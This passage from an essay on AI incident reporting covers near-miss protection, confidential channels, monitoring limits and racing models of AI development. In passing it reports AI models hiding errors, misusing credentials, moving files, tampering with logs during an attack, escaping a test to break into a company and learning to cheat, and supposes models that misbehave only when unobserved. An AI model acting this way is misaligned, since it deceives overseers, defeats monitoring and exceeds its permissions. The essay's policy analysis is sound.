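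Developers would object that secrets leak and that regulators could use what they learn to punish them. Campaigners for openness might object that a confidential channel becomes an excuse to publish nothing. Experience with self-driving cars partly supports the campaigners, since the public still can't see how many of Waymo's school bus incidents NHTSA has counted. Wei and Heim also note that an agency may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. Any confidential channel should therefore come with public totals of the incidents reported.

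### Protect reports of near misses

Car regulators have not tried anything like aviation's protection for people who report near misses, so the car evidence is only suggestive. Even Zoox's disclosure of its lane crossings was not entirely voluntary.

Other industries offer better evidence that near misses are worth collecting. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

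According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects reports of AI near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses coverage of near misses as one test of official reporting. Many proposals use aviation as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) favors Chatzipanagiotis's proposal that the EU separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a *safe harbor*, under which a company that finds a problem through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it can get a reduced penalty or none. The safe harbor would not cover serious cases or bad faith.

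Critics doubt that aviation's methods will transfer easily to AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that collections of AI incidents span many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a reporting system modeled on aviation's and, like it, run by NASA. Labor unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions, and its companies compete fiercely.

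The main drawbacks of immunity are the large number of reports it would bring in and the risk of protecting the wrong people. A company might report a known fault, gain immunity and leave the fault unfixed. Anyone the fault later harmed would rightly object. It would probably be best to give strong protection to the employee who reports a problem, and to protect the company only if it fixes the problem.

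### Incidents without outside witnesses

A television station and a school district's cameras helped reveal Waymo's school bus problem, but much of what a frontier AI developer could report happens where no outsider sees it.

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. The models were unreleased and still in training or evaluation, so no customers were using them and could complain.

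The timing of OpenAI's disclosure of the six incidents suggests that outside witnesses still matter. Reuters had uncovered the hijacking of a German wiki, and earlier that month OpenAI had confirmed it and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), the EU code that OpenAI had signed set no deadline for that kind of event. OpenAI might have disclosed the six incidents anyway, but nobody outside the company can know how many others it has on file.

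Automated monitoring is only a partial substitute. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitoring records may also be unreliable because AI agents, unlike robotaxis, may try to alter them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs.

Developers could store copies of logs where agents can't reach them, and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Employees could have a protected way to report what they see. All of these measures depend heavily on the company's cooperation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has suggested an investigative safety board for significant AI incidents. A board with the legal power to demand logs would depend much less on that cooperation, although someone would still have to alert it to incidents.

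### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Waymo's cars crash often enough for outsiders to calculate a rate. The same method would be hopeless for the disasters that frontier AI laws are mainly about. When an event has not happened in *N* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about:

*3 ÷ N*

To be confident that a frontier model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, people would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, added up across models. With 20 models in use, that would take 150 years. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the safety record of early models would be poor evidence about later ones.

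Regulators would have to rely on warning signs such as near misses instead. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This helps with cars because near misses and crashes often have the same cause. For example, a car that misjudges cyclists will usually miss them but occasionally hit one.

Nobody knows whether small AI incidents and catastrophes are related in this way. A model that misbehaved only when it expected to go undetected might leave no near misses. A fall in reports could then mean that models had become safer or better at avoiding detection. Near-miss reports are still a good way to find problems, but having few of them doesn't show that a model is safe.

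### Descriptions that help attackers

The full description of an AI incident might include a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, and anyone could copy that prompt, whereas reading that a Tesla hit a metal chain doesn't help anyone do much harm. Wei and Heim make a similar distinction, arguing that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning but that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks.

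Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Gailmard and colleagues recount that after the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US military's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a center to coordinate responses to software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw now commonly tell the software's maker first and publish after the maker has fixed it.

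Waiting to publish the details of a flaw until it is fixed works less well for AI, because developers may not be able to fix a model as easily as they patch ordinary software. If a trick works on several companies' models and none of them can block it, there may be no safe date for publishing the details. A developer could still say that a safeguard had failed and what kind of harm might result. But even this would tell attackers where to look, so for the most dangerous subjects it may be right to tell only the regulator and the other developers.

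### The racing argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader case for some secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom argues that if everyone can use the same algorithms and code, more developers will be close to the front, and the leader will have less room to be careful. Suppose it takes six months to build and test the controls for a powerful new system. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a less careful rival would overtake one with only a month's lead. Any precaution that makes the system slower or less capable would also reduce the developer's lead.

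Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put a related argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

*score = c − s*

In the model, every precaution reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions. The last parameter is enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

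If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*:

*s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

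| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals; skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivalry; skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but developers today presumably have some idea of their own capability, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% between bitter rivals, but lowers it in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals would need to agree to slow down.

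A later model gives more support to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) considers states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they are close. Overall, public information is less risky than private information, unless a small lead is likely to decide the race. The racing argument for secrecy therefore depends on how much a small lead matters. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will probably think it matters a great deal.

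### Secrets about capabilities and secrets about failures

Both racing models include information about capability, but not what a team might learn from another team's accident. If a published failure showed every developer how to be safer without slowing down, it could reduce the risk even in a close race.

Bostrom also distinguishes openness about safety from openness about capabilities. He thinks that developers should share information about potential risks, and that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful on safety because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability, which they can test more directly. Bostrom finds openness about capabilities more mixed, since it could intensify a race but would also help governments see when to intervene.

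Companies could disclose many safety failures while revealing almost nothing about their capabilities. At both Cruise and OpenAI, for example, important facts didn't reach the people who needed them. A rival couldn't build a better product by learning about these failures, but it could use them to check its own procedures.

In other failures, the capability is itself what went wrong, so a developer can't report the failure without revealing the capability. A developer that reports that its agents escaped from a test and broke into another company also tells rivals how good those agents are at hacking. Reporting that a model failed a test for help with biological weapons reveals what the model knows about biology. And a developer that explains how a particular training method taught its model to cheat gives away part of how it trains its models. Tesla similarly objected that crash data sorted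 by software version would show rivals how fast it was improving, but that knowledge would hardly have tempted a rival to risk a catastrophe.

In these cases a developer could give the regulator the full account at once, publish which safeguard failed, and hold back the details of what the model can do. Some readers would still guess those details. The developer could also delay publication until the information was less useful to rivals, but in the meantime other companies might run the same kind of test with the same weak safeguard.
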